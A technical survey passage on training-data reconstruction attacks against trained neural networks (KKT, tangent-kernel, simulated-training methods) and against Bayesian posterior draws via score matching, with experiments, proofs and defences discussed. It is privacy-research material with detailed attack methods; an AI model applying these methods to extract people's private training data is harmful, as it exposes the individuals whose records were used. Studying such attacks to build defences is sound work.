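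where $\ell_n$ is the loss on record $n$. This is again a sum of one gradient per record, for any differentiable loss and without homogeneity or endless training. (In Bayesian terms, the gradient of the log-posterior is zero at the trained weights, and a later section uses this to relate the attack to the Fisher divergence, a distance between distributions.) The coefficient is now the slope of the loss, so the records that the network still fits worst weigh most. In networks trained with squared error and two similar losses, Buzaglo and colleagues did find that the images with the highest loss were the easiest to recover.

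Weight decay can therefore make training data easier to reconstruct, even though developers use it to discourage a network from fitting that data too closely. At some strengths, it raised the number of good reconstructions well above what the special small starting weights had allowed. It also made the attack work with ordinary starting weights and on a small convolutional network. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest that without weight decay, the weights may approach the maximum-margin direction so slowly that the equation is still far from holding when training stops. With weight decay, the equation holds as soon as the gradient is small.

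They also varied the width of the network and the size of the training set. With 10 training images, they recovered all of them once the hidden layers had more than 10 neurons under cross-entropy, or more than 50 under squared error. With 500 images, they never recovered more than 8%, even at a width of 1,000. In the largest test, they trained a network with hidden layers of 10,000 neurons on 5,000 images and recovered some of them at lower quality. That network's roughly 130 million parameters gave enough equations for more than 40,000 candidate images, so extra parameters alone do not make the search succeed.

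### Starting weights and the neural tangent kernel

The equations so far describe the final weights. An attacker who also knows the starting weights can use the change between the two. Developers who train from scratch seldom publish their starting weights, but many developers fine-tune a public model on a small dataset of their own, and in that case anyone can download the starting weights.

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, use a property of very wide networks. As the width grows, each weight has to move less to fit the data, and the output becomes almost linear in the change:

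$$f(\theta,x)\approx f(\theta_0,x)+(\theta-\theta_0)^\top\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x).$$

The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity of two records by the inner product of their gradients, and in this regime it stays fixed throughout training. Each record then pushes the weights along a single direction, so training with squared error produces the total change

$$\theta-\theta_0=\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_n\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x_n),$$

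where $a_n$ is proportional to the network's error on record $n$, added up over the whole training run. The attacker minimises the squared distance between the two sides, as before. Being off the margin no longer hides a record. Its coefficient is exactly zero only if the other records already predict its label perfectly. Records that the network fits quickly still have small coefficients, which makes them hard to tell from noise, so unusual records are the most exposed.

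Loo and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinite width, reducing this distance to zero recovers the entire training set, provided every record is a vector of length 1. In that limit, the distance becomes a maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average features of two datasets. The tangent kernel's features are rich enough that this discrepancy is zero only when the two datasets are the same.

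They tested finite networks with widths from 256 to 4,096 on 20 to 500 images. The best reconstructions from the widest networks looked identical to the originals apart from slight noise. At each width, quality held up for a certain number of images and then dropped sharply. For a network of width 1,024 trained on 200 digits, it dropped after about 80 images. The attack did worse the more the kernel had changed during training, and better when they forced the network to behave linearly.

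Loo and colleagues also examined the 2022 attack by Haim and colleagues and called it brittle. Even in the best published results, over 70% of the reconstructions were poor, and Haim and colleagues had chosen the settings by comparing the output with the training images, which a real attacker could not do. When Loo and colleagues repeated the training, the squared length of the weights rose only from about 333 to 377. The starting weights still made up much of the total, so training had probably not reached the maximum-margin direction. The theory behind the attack can therefore explain only part of why it works. Loo and colleagues' method, with fixed settings, did clearly better than the 2022 attack on the 50 or so best-recovered digits at a similar width, but worse on CIFAR-10.

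Fine-tuning is the realistic case. Loo and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18, an 18-layer version of the ResNet classifier, on one to five images per class and recovered only some of the images, at limited quality.

Deleting the exposed records is a poor defence. Loo and colleagues started with 900 CIFAR-10 images and repeatedly removed the 20 that were easiest to reconstruct, shrinking the network to match the smaller dataset. Each time, other images became easy to reconstruct, and the best reconstructions improved.

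### Parameters against records times dimension

Infinite-width results don't show how many parameters an attacker needs in practice. Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) answer this question for a simplified model, the random-features network, in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*. The network has two layers. The first has fixed random weights and turns a record $x$ into a list of $p$ features $\varphi(x)$. Training adjusts only the $p$ output weights. If these start at zero and training minimises squared error without a regulariser, they end as a combination of the feature lists of the $N$ training records.

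The attacker can compute the best coefficients directly for any set of candidate records, so the attacker searches only for the records. The loss is the squared length of the part of $\theta$ that no combination of the candidates' features can reproduce.

For records of $d$ numbers each, the threshold is $p\gg dN$, which matches the equation count. More precisely, $p$ must grow faster than $dN\log^2d$, while $N$ grows no faster than $d$. Iurada and colleagues prove that, above this threshold, if the candidates' features can reproduce the features of every training record, then each candidate is close to a training record. They also prove that several candidates cannot copy one record while another record is left out, but only for the case of two records.

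These theorems assume that the attacker knows every combination of the training features. Real weights are only one such combination, so the evidence for the attack comes from experiments. With 100 photographs of frogs and trucks, $dN$ is 307,200. The network could fit all the labels with little more than 100 parameters, but the reconstruction error fell only when $p$ approached $dN$. At ten times $dN$, about 3 million parameters, the attack recovered all 100 images. With ReLU, the attack can return some images as negatives, because the features don't determine a record's sign. The method also worked on ordinary two-layer networks and on residual networks.

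*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, May 2026) proves that the attack itself succeeds at finite width. If the attacker finds the exact minimum and the random-features network is wide enough, then with high probability every training record has a reconstruction closer to it than the smallest distance allowed between two training records. The proof requires a smooth, bounded activation, such as the hyperbolic tangent, so it does not cover ReLU. It also requires records of equal length and coefficients that all exceed some minimum $c$.

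The theorem requires a very large width, which grows with $d$ and with the fourth power of the ratio of the coefficients' summed sizes to $c$. That ratio is at least $N$, so for 100 records its fourth power is at least 100 million. The theorem shows that some finite width is enough, but the experiments by Iurada and colleagues are a far better guide to how large the width must be.

Tansley and colleagues also show how an attacker can reduce the dimension of the problem. If the training records lie in an $r$-dimensional linear subspace, $r$ replaces $d$ in the width requirement. The attacker can find this subspace from the weights. Each gradient step adds a linear combination of training records to each row of the first layer's weight matrix, so without weight decay, every row of the total change is also such a combination. A standard matrix factorisation of the total change then reveals the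 subspace.

Searching only the subspace that the training data spans helps even with ordinary photographs, since 100 images span at most 100 dimensions whatever their resolution. The attacker can describe each CIFAR-10 image with 100 numbers instead of 3,072 pixel values, which cuts the unknowns for 100 images from 307,200 to 10,000. On artificial data with 60 values per record and 30 true dimensions, the method needed a network about half as wide as a full search did. It also did better than the full search on 100 CIFAR-10 images. In wide networks, using the first layer to find the subspace and only the last layer to find the images was faster and more accurate than using every weight.

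### Replaying the training run

The tangent-kernel attack assumes that each record pushes the weights in nearly the same direction throughout training. Tian and colleagues measured how closely this holds by comparing each record's gradients at different times, with a score of 1 meaning that the direction never changed. A simple network of width 1,000 scored 0.93 and ResNet-18 scored 0.60. For networks like ResNet-18, they imitate the whole training process instead of using the single equation.

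This attack requires the starting weights and the training algorithm. The attacker trains a copy of the network from the same starting weights on dummy images, which are pure noise at first, and compares the direction in which the copy's weights moved with the direction in which the original network's weights moved. The attacker then works backward through every simulated training step to calculate how each pixel affects the difference between the two directions, adjusts the pixels to reduce it, and trains the copy again. A smoothness penalty steers the dummy images towards natural pictures.

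Tian and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 on small sets of CIFAR-10 images and compared their attack with Loo and colleagues' tangent-kernel attack (below) and Buzaglo and colleagues' final-weights attack. The scores are average SSIM values.

| Training images | Simulated training | Tangent-kernel attack | Final-weights attack | Hours for simulated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.198 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 6.1 |
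| 80 | 0.217 | 0.046 | 0.025 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.027 | 13.7 |
| 120 | 0.120 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 15.4 |

Simulated training performs better in every comparison, although the final-weights attack was at a disadvantage because it relies on weight decay or very small starting weights. Tian and colleagues count about 80 of the 120 images as reconstructed, but the number depends on the standard used. With an average score of 0.12, at most 36 images could reach the 0.4 threshold that Buzaglo and colleagues used, provided no image scores below zero. Many of the 80 are recognisable, but they are rougher than the images that earlier attacks recovered from simpler networks.

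The attacker doesn't need to know every training detail exactly. For a network trained in batches of 20, guesses of 12 and 32 worked about as well as the true value, once the attacker picked a learning rate (the size of the training steps) that reduced the mismatch quickly. The number of records matters more. With 60 dummy images for 40 real ones, the attack recovered all 40, and the other 20 dummy images had little effect on the weights. With only 20 dummy images, the attack merged real images, and one result looked like a blend of two frogs.

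The method also works on larger images and text. Tian and colleagues recovered 10 full-size images from a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and short sentences from TinyBERT, a small language model. They recovered some sentences word for word and others with the words in the wrong order.

The main obstacle to reconstructing larger datasets is memory. The attacker has to store every step of the simulated training to trace the error back through those steps, and 120 small images took 22 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of the graphics card.

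## Are the reconstructed records the real ones?

Unlike the researchers in the last section, a real attacker cannot compare the candidates with the training images and can only check how well they explain the weights. Candidates that explain the weights perfectly can still be wrong, because for many networks other datasets satisfy the same equations, although for some networks only the real records do.

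### Splitting and merging records

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, describe two ways to turn real records into false ones without changing the fit. Both rely on a property of ReLU networks. A neuron is active on a record if its weighted sum of the inputs is positive, and the list of active neurons is the record's activation pattern. Among inputs that share a pattern, the gradient with respect to the weights is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

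$$\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x)=Ax+c.$$

The KKT equation sums these gradients, so if several records share a label and a pattern, the equation depends on those records only through their weighted sum and total weight.

A network with one neuron, $f=v\max(0,\,w_1s+w_2t)$, is enough to show a split. Suppose its only training record is (4,0), with label +1. The smallest weights that give this record an output of 1 are $w_1=0.5$, $w_2=0$ and $v=0.5$. At an active record the gradient is $(vs,\;vt,\;w_1s+w_2t)$, which is (2, 0, 2) at (4,0). A multiplier of 0.25 gives back the weights:

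$$(0.5,\,0,\,0.5)=0.25\,(2,\,0,\,2).$$

Now replace the record with (4,3) and (4,−3), each with half the multiplier:

$$0.125\,(2,\,1.5,\,2)+0.125\,(2,\,-1.5,\,2)=(0.5,\,0,\,0.5).$$

The false pair fits the released parameters exactly. Both of its records also have an output of 1, so they lie on the margin, and the maximum-margin problem has the same solution for the pair as for the single record. The pair (4,3000) and (4,−3000) would fit just as well.

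A split can be uneven, with one copy moving a distance $a$ and the other a distance $b$ in the opposite direction. Their multipliers are then $\lambda b/(a+b)$ and $\lambda a/(a+b)$. Merging reverses a split by replacing two records that have the same label and pattern with one record at their weighted average.

Some splits are easy to detect by comparing outputs. Replacing (4,0) with (6,0) and (2,0) also balances the equation, but the outputs are 1.5 and 0.5, whereas real margin records all have the same signed output. The attack by Haim and colleagues does not check this condition, so it would accept the pair. An attacker who compared the outputs would reject it but still accept (4,3) and (4,−3).

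### Why false records can lie far away

The second coordinate can change freely in this example because $w_2$ is zero. In a two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions, each neuron's input weights are a weighted sum of training records. A direction perpendicular to every record is therefore perpendicular to every neuron's input weights, and moving an input in that direction changes neither the output nor the activation pattern.

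Refael and colleagues prove that if some direction is perpendicular to every training record, there are false training sets at any distance from the real one, with every false record on the margin. Such a direction always exists when there are fewer records than values in each record. Haim and colleagues used 500 CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072 values each, which leaves at least 2,572 independent directions of this kind. The theorem covers two-layer networks and Haim and colleagues' network had three layers, but the first-layer weights have the same form in both.

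An attacker can rule out these distant sets by assuming that the records lie in the subspace spanned by the first-layer weights. Tansley and colleagues used this subspace to shrink the search. In the example, the subspace is the horizontal axis, and projecting (4,3) and (4,−3) onto it gives (4,0) twice. But if the developer had trained on (4,3) and (4,−3), the projection would return a record that was not in the data.

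When the records do span the input space, the guaranteed splits are shorter. Suppose that no record extends more than $\gamma$ along some direction of length 1, and that the weights miss the KKT equation by $r$. Then a record $x$ can move either way along that direction by up to

$$\min_j\;\frac{|w_j^\top x+b_j|}{r+\gamma\,|v_j|\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

without changing its activation pattern. Here $w_j$, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are the input weights, bias and output weight of neuron $j$. Data that are nearly flat in some direction have a small $\gamma$ and allow longer splits. But one neuron on the verge of switching on or off can make the guaranteed distance tiny, and a wide network has many neurons that might be on the verge.

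The distance grows as $r$ shrinks, and Refael and colleagues conclude that longer training makes a network less exposed to the attack, but their experiments did not vary the length of training. The attack also needs a small $r$. Further training makes both the real and the false records fit better.

### Where real searches end

False solutions matter because the search can end at them instead of the real records. To test where the search ends, Refael and colleagues drew 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions and labelled them by the sign of their first coordinate. They trained a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons on the points for 500,000 passes, then ran the attack with candidates that started on spheres of different radii. The objective ended between 330 and 332 in every run, but the five best reconstructions were farther from the real data the more the starting radius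 differed from 1.

The objective therefore could not be used to tell good runs from bad ones. But the test does not show that the search found the false sets in the theorem, because those would bring the objective to zero. Refael and colleagues do not report the objective's value at the real points.

A second test used the CIFAR-10 network that Haim and colleagues had attacked, but hid the range of the data by adding a constant to every pixel. With a shift of 0.5, the best results kept vague features of a few training images. With a shift of 5, the attack failed completely. The results looked like averages of several images, which is what merging would produce.

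This test is weaker evidence than it seems, because Refael and colleagues did not retrain the network on the shifted images. They edited the first-layer biases so that the network gave the same outputs for the shifted images as it had for the originals, and called this conceptually equivalent. But the real shifted images, with their old multipliers, no longer satisfy the KKT equation that the attack tries to solve. Shifting the records by $u$ adds $u$ times a neuron's old bias to the right-hand side of the equation for its input weights, and the edit leaves those weights unchanged. The attack may have failed because of this mismatch and not because the attacker didn't know the range.

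Refael and colleagues also propose a secret shift as a defence, but note that an attacker might infer the range from the model. A simpler problem with open weights is that the developer has to publish the shift, because users have to apply it to their own inputs.

Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the starting point in *Training Data Reconstruction*, using a different attack that searches for training images that would produce the released weights. They attacked two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one linear and one with a hidden layer of 6,144 neurons, from three kinds of starting image. The last two columns give the squared distance between the released weights and the weights produced by training on the reconstructed images.

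| Starting images | Result | Linear | Hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Noise | 0.0011 | 0.00006 |
| The real training images | The training images or close copies | 0.0014 | 0.0017 |
| Other CIFAR-10 images | The starting images | 0.0030 | 0.0064 |

All the distances are small. For the network with a hidden layer, noise explained the weights about 28 times better than close copies of the real images did.

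The attack by Buzaglo and colleagues also depended on its starting point. When it started from ordinary random noise, at most three results resembled natural images. With the original paper's finely tuned noise level, it returned recognisable training images. But Runkel and colleagues singled out five convincing results, and one had no close match in the training set, which a reader could not have known from the picture alone. When they started the attack from other CIFAR-10 photographs, most results stayed close to those photographs, although one real training image emerged.

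Even within a single run, reconstructions can become less accurate while their fit keeps improving. When Shen and colleagues repeated the 2022 attack on 500 images, the objective fell steadily, but the match to the training images improved at first and then got worse.

### When the weights do determine the records

Shen and colleagues proved the results from the last section on networks whose neurons raise their input to a power $k$. The KKT equation for such a neuron's input weights is

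$$w_j=k\,v_j\sum_i\lambda_iy_i\,(w_j^\top x_i)^{k-1}\,x_i.$$

At $k=1$ the bracket disappears, leaving the same weighted sum of records for every neuron. At $k=2$ the equations depend on the records only through the second-moment matrix $\sum_i\lambda_iy_i\,x_ix_i^\top$, which different records can share. For example, the records (1,0) and (0,1), with equal multipliers and labels, have the same matrix as their rotations by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). For a neuron with input weights (1,0), the sum $\sum_i(w^\top x_i)\,x_i$ is (1,0) for both pairs. At $k=3$ the bracket is squared, and the sum is (1,0) for the original pair but (0, 0.71) for the rotated one, so the two pairs no longer satisfy the same equations.

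The proof for $k=3$ treats each neuron as one measurement of an unknown quadratic function. Determining this function takes as many independent measurements as there are products of two inputs. For 784 inputs, that requires $784\times785/2 = 307{,}720$ neurons.

The network must be wide enough, and its measurements must also be independent. Each neuron's input weights are a combination of the margin records, so if these records do not span all 784 dimensions, no number of neurons can provide enough independent measurements. The last step of the proof also requires the margin records to be linearly independent, so there can be at most 784 of them. Both conditions can therefore hold for digit-sized images only when exactly 784 records lie on the margin. The argument could probably be repeated inside the subspace that the records span, which would reduce the required width to 5,050 neurons for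 100 margin records, but the attacker would then have to assume that the records lie in that subspace.

The requirement that the records span the space also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict Refael and colleagues. A split along a direction perpendicular to all the records works in a cubic network just as it does in a ReLU network, but no such direction exists when the records span the space.

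Even when the equations have a single solution, the search can stall before reaching it. Shen and colleagues propose sample splitting as a remedy. When the curvature of the objective shows that two slightly separated copies of a candidate would fit better than one, the attacker replaces the candidate with such a pair and gives each copy half the multiplier. In the attack by Loo and colleagues on 100 images, sample splitting improved 21 of the 25 reconstructions singled out for comparison, for both digits and photographs. Photographs whose reconstructions were poor to begin with hardly changed. Within one activation region of a ReLU network, a split does not change the objective, so sample splitting cannot resolve the ambiguity there.

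### What ReLU networks reveal

In a two-layer ReLU network, the KKT equations for neuron $j$ are

$$\frac{w_j}{v_j}=\sum_{i\ \text{active}}\lambda_iy_i\,x_i,\qquad \frac{b_j}{v_j}=\sum_{i\ \text{active}}\lambda_iy_i,$$

where the sums include only records on which the neuron is active. Suppose one neuron is active on records 1 and 2 and another only on record 1. Subtracting the second neuron's sums from the first's leaves $\lambda_2y_2x_2$ and $\lambda_2y_2$, and dividing one by the other gives record 2 exactly. If the two records have the same activation pattern, they appear together in every sum, and no subtraction separates them.

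The attacker doesn't know which records activate which neurons, so this alone is not an attack. But it shows that the weights can hold individual records even though each equation contains only sums. With more neurons pointing in different directions, two records are less likely to share a complete pattern, and the region in which a record can split is smaller. This fits Buzaglo and colleagues' finding that more training images could be reconstructed from wider networks. Refael and colleagues do not report how often real images share a pattern in a trained network.

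The random-features theorem of Iurada and colleagues applies to networks that avoid these problems. These networks have random first-layer weights, which leave no perpendicular directions, and a smooth, non-linear activation. The theorem would fail with a linear activation, because sums and differences of the records, rescaled to the right length, would work as well as the records themselves. It also assumes exactly as many candidates as training records, which rules out any single split or merge.

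*Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, 2024) proves that an attack works on two-layer ReLU networks when each record is a single number. The graph of such a network is a line with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. By the equations above, two neurons that are active on the same training records have their kinks in the same place. Of any three neighbouring kinks, at least two belong to neurons that switch on in the same direction. Because those two kinks are in different places, a training record on the margin must lie between them. The two line segments between the three kinks reach a margin value at most at four points, so at least one of those points is a real training record.

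Where the graph runs flat along the margin, any point on that stretch could be a training record. In that case, at least one of two neighbouring kinks is provably a training record. Overall, at least a quarter of the attacker's candidates are real, however many records or neurons there are.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker knows the margin's value and that at least one neuron is active on every record. It also assumes that the weights are a local minimum of the maximum-margin problem, which training does not always reach. If the weights are slightly off, the attack returns short intervals instead of points, as long as the graph is not too flat where it crosses the margin. Smorodinsky and colleagues give no reconstruction guarantee for records with more than one input.

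### How much a data prior helps

Knowing the range of pixel values limits how far away false records can be, but it doesn't identify the real ones. In the one-neuron example, a range of −5 to 5 excludes (4,3000) but still allows (4,3).

The allowed range of pixel values helps most with pixels at either end of it. A split raises a pixel's value in one copy and lowers it in the other, so a fully black pixel cannot change without leaving the range in one of them. Most of a handwritten digit image is black background, so only the pixels in and around the strokes can vary. In a photograph with few fully black or white pixels, many more pixels can vary. The attacker must also be able to apply the range to the original pixel values, but many developers subtract an average image before training.

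Knowing the length of the records is a stronger constraint. The average of two different points on a sphere lies inside it, so if all records have the same known length, no record can split into two others and no two can merge. Iurada et al. and Loo et al. both assume a known length in their theorems. Some ambiguity can remain for ReLU networks, because two records with the same activation pattern, label and multiplier can rotate about their average without changing their lengths or their sum, as long as they stay in the same activation region.

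In the sphere test, Refael and colleagues used the radius only to place the starting candidates, which could then drift off the sphere. An attacker who knew the radius could have kept the candidates on the sphere throughout, so the test probably understates how much knowing the radius helps.

### Can an attacker tell which records are real?

Under some conditions, a network's output is a good test of whether a record was in its training data. Smorodinsky and colleagues consider two-layer ReLU networks trained on a few records, each with many inputs, so that any two records are nearly perpendicular. They prove that, with high probability, every training record lies on the margin, while a fresh record from the same population has a much smaller output. For 20 training records, the theory requires roughly 400 inputs, but in experiments nearly all fresh records fell below the margin with 100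 inputs, and about 80% did with 20.

This test works for a record that the attacker obtained elsewhere, such as a photograph of a particular person. It works less well for the attack's own output, because the attack searches for candidates that fit the weights. For example, the false record (4,3) would pass because it lies exactly on the margin.

Repeating the attack gives better evidence that a reconstructed record is real. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, attacked small classifiers trained on the outputs of large public image models. They ran the attack 50 to 100 times per classifier with different settings, which produced 25,000 to 50,000 candidates. They grouped similar candidates and took a representative from each group, which let them identify training images without consulting the training set.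 The false results that Runkel and colleagues found depended on the starting point, so a candidate that recurs from different random starts is more likely to be real. It could still be false, because several runs could merge the same images in the same way.

An attacker with similar data can also estimate the error rate in advance. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes an attack that trains many imitation models, then trains another network to reconstruct records from their weights. The attacker knows the imitation models' training data, and so can count true and false reconstructions. With 10 training images and a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate was 43% for handwritten digits, 39% for faces and 22% for CIFAR-10. With 40 training images, it fell to around 5% for all three.

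## How is training data reconstructed from a Bayesian posterior?

Most attacks on ordinary networks rely on an equation that holds only at the trained weights. A posterior draw is a plausible parameter setting but almost never the best one, so the equation fails at any single draw. In 2025, Wynne introduced an attack that uses all the draws together. The attacker adjusts an invented dataset until the posterior it would produce matches the draws. On a small regression model, the attack recovered the number of training records and the means and variances of both variables, but no individual record.

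### A weighted dataset as the target

The attacker chooses a number $M$ of pseudo-records $z_1,\dots,z_M$ and gives each one a weight $w_m$. Wynne describes the real and the invented dataset in the same way, as units of mass placed at points:

$$P_X=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\delta_{x_n},\qquad P_{w,Z}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\,\delta_{z_m}.$$

Here $\delta_x$ is one unit of mass at the point $x$, and the attacker tries to make $P_{w,Z}$ resemble $P_X$. Wynne calls $P_X$ the unnormalised empirical distribution because its total mass is $N$ rather than 1. Dividing by $N$ would give an ordinary probability distribution but lose the number of records, which affects the posterior's width.

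Since the attacker doesn't know $N$, the chosen $M$ will usually be wrong, and the weights make up for this. Fifty pseudo-records with an average weight of 8.68 have the same total mass as 434 records. In Bayes' rule each weight becomes an exponent,

$$\pi_{w,Z}(\theta)\;\propto\;\pi_0(\theta)\prod_{m=1}^{M}l(\theta,z_m)^{w_m},$$

so a weight of 3 has the same effect as entering the record three times. The attacks on ordinary networks also fit a coefficient for each candidate, but they discard the coefficients after the search. In Wynne's attack the weights are part of the answer.

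Wynne states that a perfect match requires $M=N$ and a weight of 1 on every pseudo-record. That is slightly too strict, since two pseudo-records in the same place with weights of 0.5 each could match one real record, and surplus pseudo-records could have a weight of zero.

### Score matching with data and parameters exchanged

The attacker has to compare a posterior known only through draws with a pseudo-posterior whose normalising constant is unknown. The constant also changes whenever the pseudo-data change. Working with the score, the gradient of the log-probability, avoids this problem because the constant disappears when the attacker differentiates. The score of the pseudo-posterior is

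$$s_{w,Z}(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_0(\theta)+\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\nabla_\theta\log l(\theta,z_m),$$

and the attacker can compute every term in it. The Fisher divergence measures how far this score is from the score $s_X$ of the real posterior, on average over the real posterior:

$$\mathrm{FD}(\pi_X,\pi_{w,Z})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_X}\bigl\|s_X(\theta)-s_{w,Z}(\theta)\bigr\|^2.$$

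The attacker can't compute $s_X$, which depends on the real records. Song, Garg and colleagues (2019), in *Sliced Score Matching*, credit Hyvärinen with the solution. Expanding the square gives three terms. The average of $\tfrac12\|s_X\|^2$ does not depend on the pseudo-data, so the attacker can ignore it, and the average of $\tfrac12\|s_{w,Z}\|^2$ involves only known functions. That leaves the product of the two scores. With one parameter, $s_X=\pi_X'/\pi_X$, and integration by parts gives

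$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_X}[s_X\,s_{w,Z}]=\int\pi_X'(\theta)\,s_{w,Z}(\theta)\,d\theta=-\int\pi_X(\theta)\,s_{w,Z}'(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

This holds if $\pi_X s_{w,Z}$ falls to zero at the edges of the parameter space. The unknown score is gone, and what remains is an average over the real posterior, which the attacker can estimate from the draws. With several parameters, the derivative becomes the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each parameter. Given $T$ draws $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$, the attacker minimises

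$$J(w,Z)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[\operatorname{tr}\nabla_\theta^2\log\pi_{w,Z}(\theta_t)+\tfrac12\bigl\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{w,Z}(\theta_t)\bigr\|^2\Bigr].$$

The squared gradient is small when the draws lie near a flat point of the pseudo-posterior. The trace is very negative when that point is a sharp peak. Minimising the sum therefore puts a peak at the draws, with a width that matches their spread.

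Statisticians call this method score matching and normally use it to fit a model to data. In *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, a neural network learns the score of a data distribution from samples. Wynne instead treats the posterior draws as the data and the pseudo-records and weights as the adjustable parameters.

The three numbers 2, 4 and 9 from the earlier section show the method at work. With noise of variance 1 and a standard normal prior, the pseudo-posterior's score is $S-(W+1)\theta$, where $W=\sum w_m$ and $S=\sum w_mz_m$. If the draws have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the objective is

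$$J=-(W+1)+\tfrac12\Bigl[(W+1)^2v+\bigl(S-(W+1)\mu\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The objective is smallest when the total weight is $W=1/v-1$ and the weighted sum is $S=\mu/v$. The exact posterior has $\mu=3.75$ and $v=0.25$, so $W=3$ and $S=15$, which are the real count and sum of the data.

### Why slicing is cheaper

Computing the trace takes a lot of computation for large models. Song and colleagues count $D+1$ gradient operations for a model with $D$ parameters, because each second derivative needs its own pass. They instead estimate the trace by averaging the curvature along a few random directions. For a direction $u$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the expected value of $u^\top\nabla^2_\theta\log\pi_{w,Z}\,u$ equals the trace, and using $K$ directions requires $K+1$ operations. With a million parameters and ten directions, that is 11 operations per draw instead of 1,000,001.

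Wynne proves that the sliced divergence, averaged over standard normal directions, equals the Fisher divergence. Slicing therefore adds noise to each step but does not change which features of the data the attacker can recover.

At each step, the attacker samples new directions, estimates $J$, differentiates it with respect to the pseudo-records and weights, and adjusts them slightly to reduce $J$. An attacker with some prior knowledge of the data can add a penalty to the objective, as in the attacks on ordinary networks.

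### The test on mothers and children

Wynne tested the attack on the posteriordb model that predicts children's test scores from their mothers' IQ scores. The model has a flat prior on the intercept and slope, and a wide Cauchy prior on the spread of scores around the line. Wynne took the last 1,000 reference draws and ran the attack with 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 pseudo-records.

The mothers' scores started as standard normal noise, so they were close to 0 instead of 100. The children's scores started around the line given by the average of the draws, and every weight started at 1. Wynne used ten random directions per draw and the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam moves a value by roughly its learning rate at each step, so a mother's score needs on the order of 100,000 steps to get from 0 to 100. Slicing did not reduce the computation here, because with only three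 parameters the exact trace takes four gradient operations, while ten directions take 11.

Wynne reports the results as curves that converge to the real number of records and the real mean and variance of each score. The table compares the real values with the starting values and with a guess that needs no posterior. The real values come from the course notes *Linear Models*, which use the same dataset. The starting values and the guess use an intercept of 25.7, a slope of 0.6 and a spread of 18.3, from a fit of the same regression in the online tutorial *Bayesian Regression*.

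| | Real data | Start of the attack | Guess from a point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 434 | 50 to 1,600 | none |
| Mothers' mean | 100.00 | about 0 | 100 |
| Mothers' standard deviation | 15.00 | about 1 | 15 |
| Children's mean | 86.80 | about 26 | 85.7 |
| Children's standard deviation | 20.41 | about 18 | 20.4 |

The guess assumes that IQ scores are scaled to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as they usually are. The fitted line then predicts a mean child score of $25.7+0.6\times100=85.7$, and most of the gap to 86.80 comes from rounding the slope. The predicted standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.6^2\times15^2+18.3^2}\approx20.4$. An attacker with an ordinary point estimate and a little general knowledge would therefore have got four of the five results almost exactly. The test shows that the method works, but here the posterior added little more than the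 number of families.

Wynne suggests that an attacker could use the recovered statistics to infer more, such as the ages of the children or mothers. The dataset records the mothers' ages, but this regression doesn't use them. An attacker could learn about ages from the draws only to the extent that age is related to the test scores.

The pseudo-records reveal nothing about individual families, because the exact posterior of this model fixes only six sums, and three weighted pseudo-records are enough to match them. For the mothers' scores alone, two pseudo-records at 85 and 115, each with a weight of 217, reproduce the count, mean and standard deviation. In a run with 1,600 pseudo-records, six sums are far too few to determine every value, so each pseudo-record's final value depends on its starting value.

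### How precise are 1,000 draws?

For this model, the attacker doesn't need a search. They can subtract the average intercept and slope from each draw, divide by that draw's spread $\sigma$, and compute the covariance matrix of the results. Under the flat prior, inverting this matrix gives the number of records, the sum of the mothers' scores and the sum of their squared scores, as with the covariance matrix that statistical software reports.

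The accuracy of the reconstruction also depends on the number of draws. With 1,000 independent draws, the typical error in the mothers' mean is about $15/\sqrt{1000}$, or half an IQ point. The relative error in the number of records is about $\sqrt{2/1000}$, or 4.5%, which is 19 families. With 10,000 draws the error falls to about 6 families, and finding the exact number reliably would take several million draws. Score matching estimates the same quantities from the same draws, so its errors should be similar in size.

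### Pseudo-coresets

Statisticians were already building small datasets that reproduce a posterior, in order to speed up sampling, which is slow when there are many records because each evaluation uses all of them. A coreset is a small weighted subset of the data, used in place of the full dataset. Manousakas, Xu and colleagues, in *Bayesian Pseudocoresets* (2020), use invented records instead of a subset. When the unknown is the mean of Gaussian data, they prove that the error of even the best small coreset grows with the number of dimensions, while a single invented record at the data's mean, weighted by the number of records $N$, gives the exact posterior.

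A pseudo-coreset, like the output of Wynne's attack, is a set of pseudo-records and weights. Its builder has the data and wants to avoid computing the posterior, whereas an attacker has to recover the data from the posterior, so they can't always use the same measure of distance. Manousakas and colleagues minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the difference between the log-probabilities under the pseudo-posterior and the real posterior, weighted by the pseudo-posterior. At every step they sample from the pseudo-posterior and evaluate the likelihood of a batch of real records, which an attacker doesn't have. The Fisher divergence averages over the real posterior, so an attacker can use the released draws and doesn't need to sample from the pseudo-posterior.

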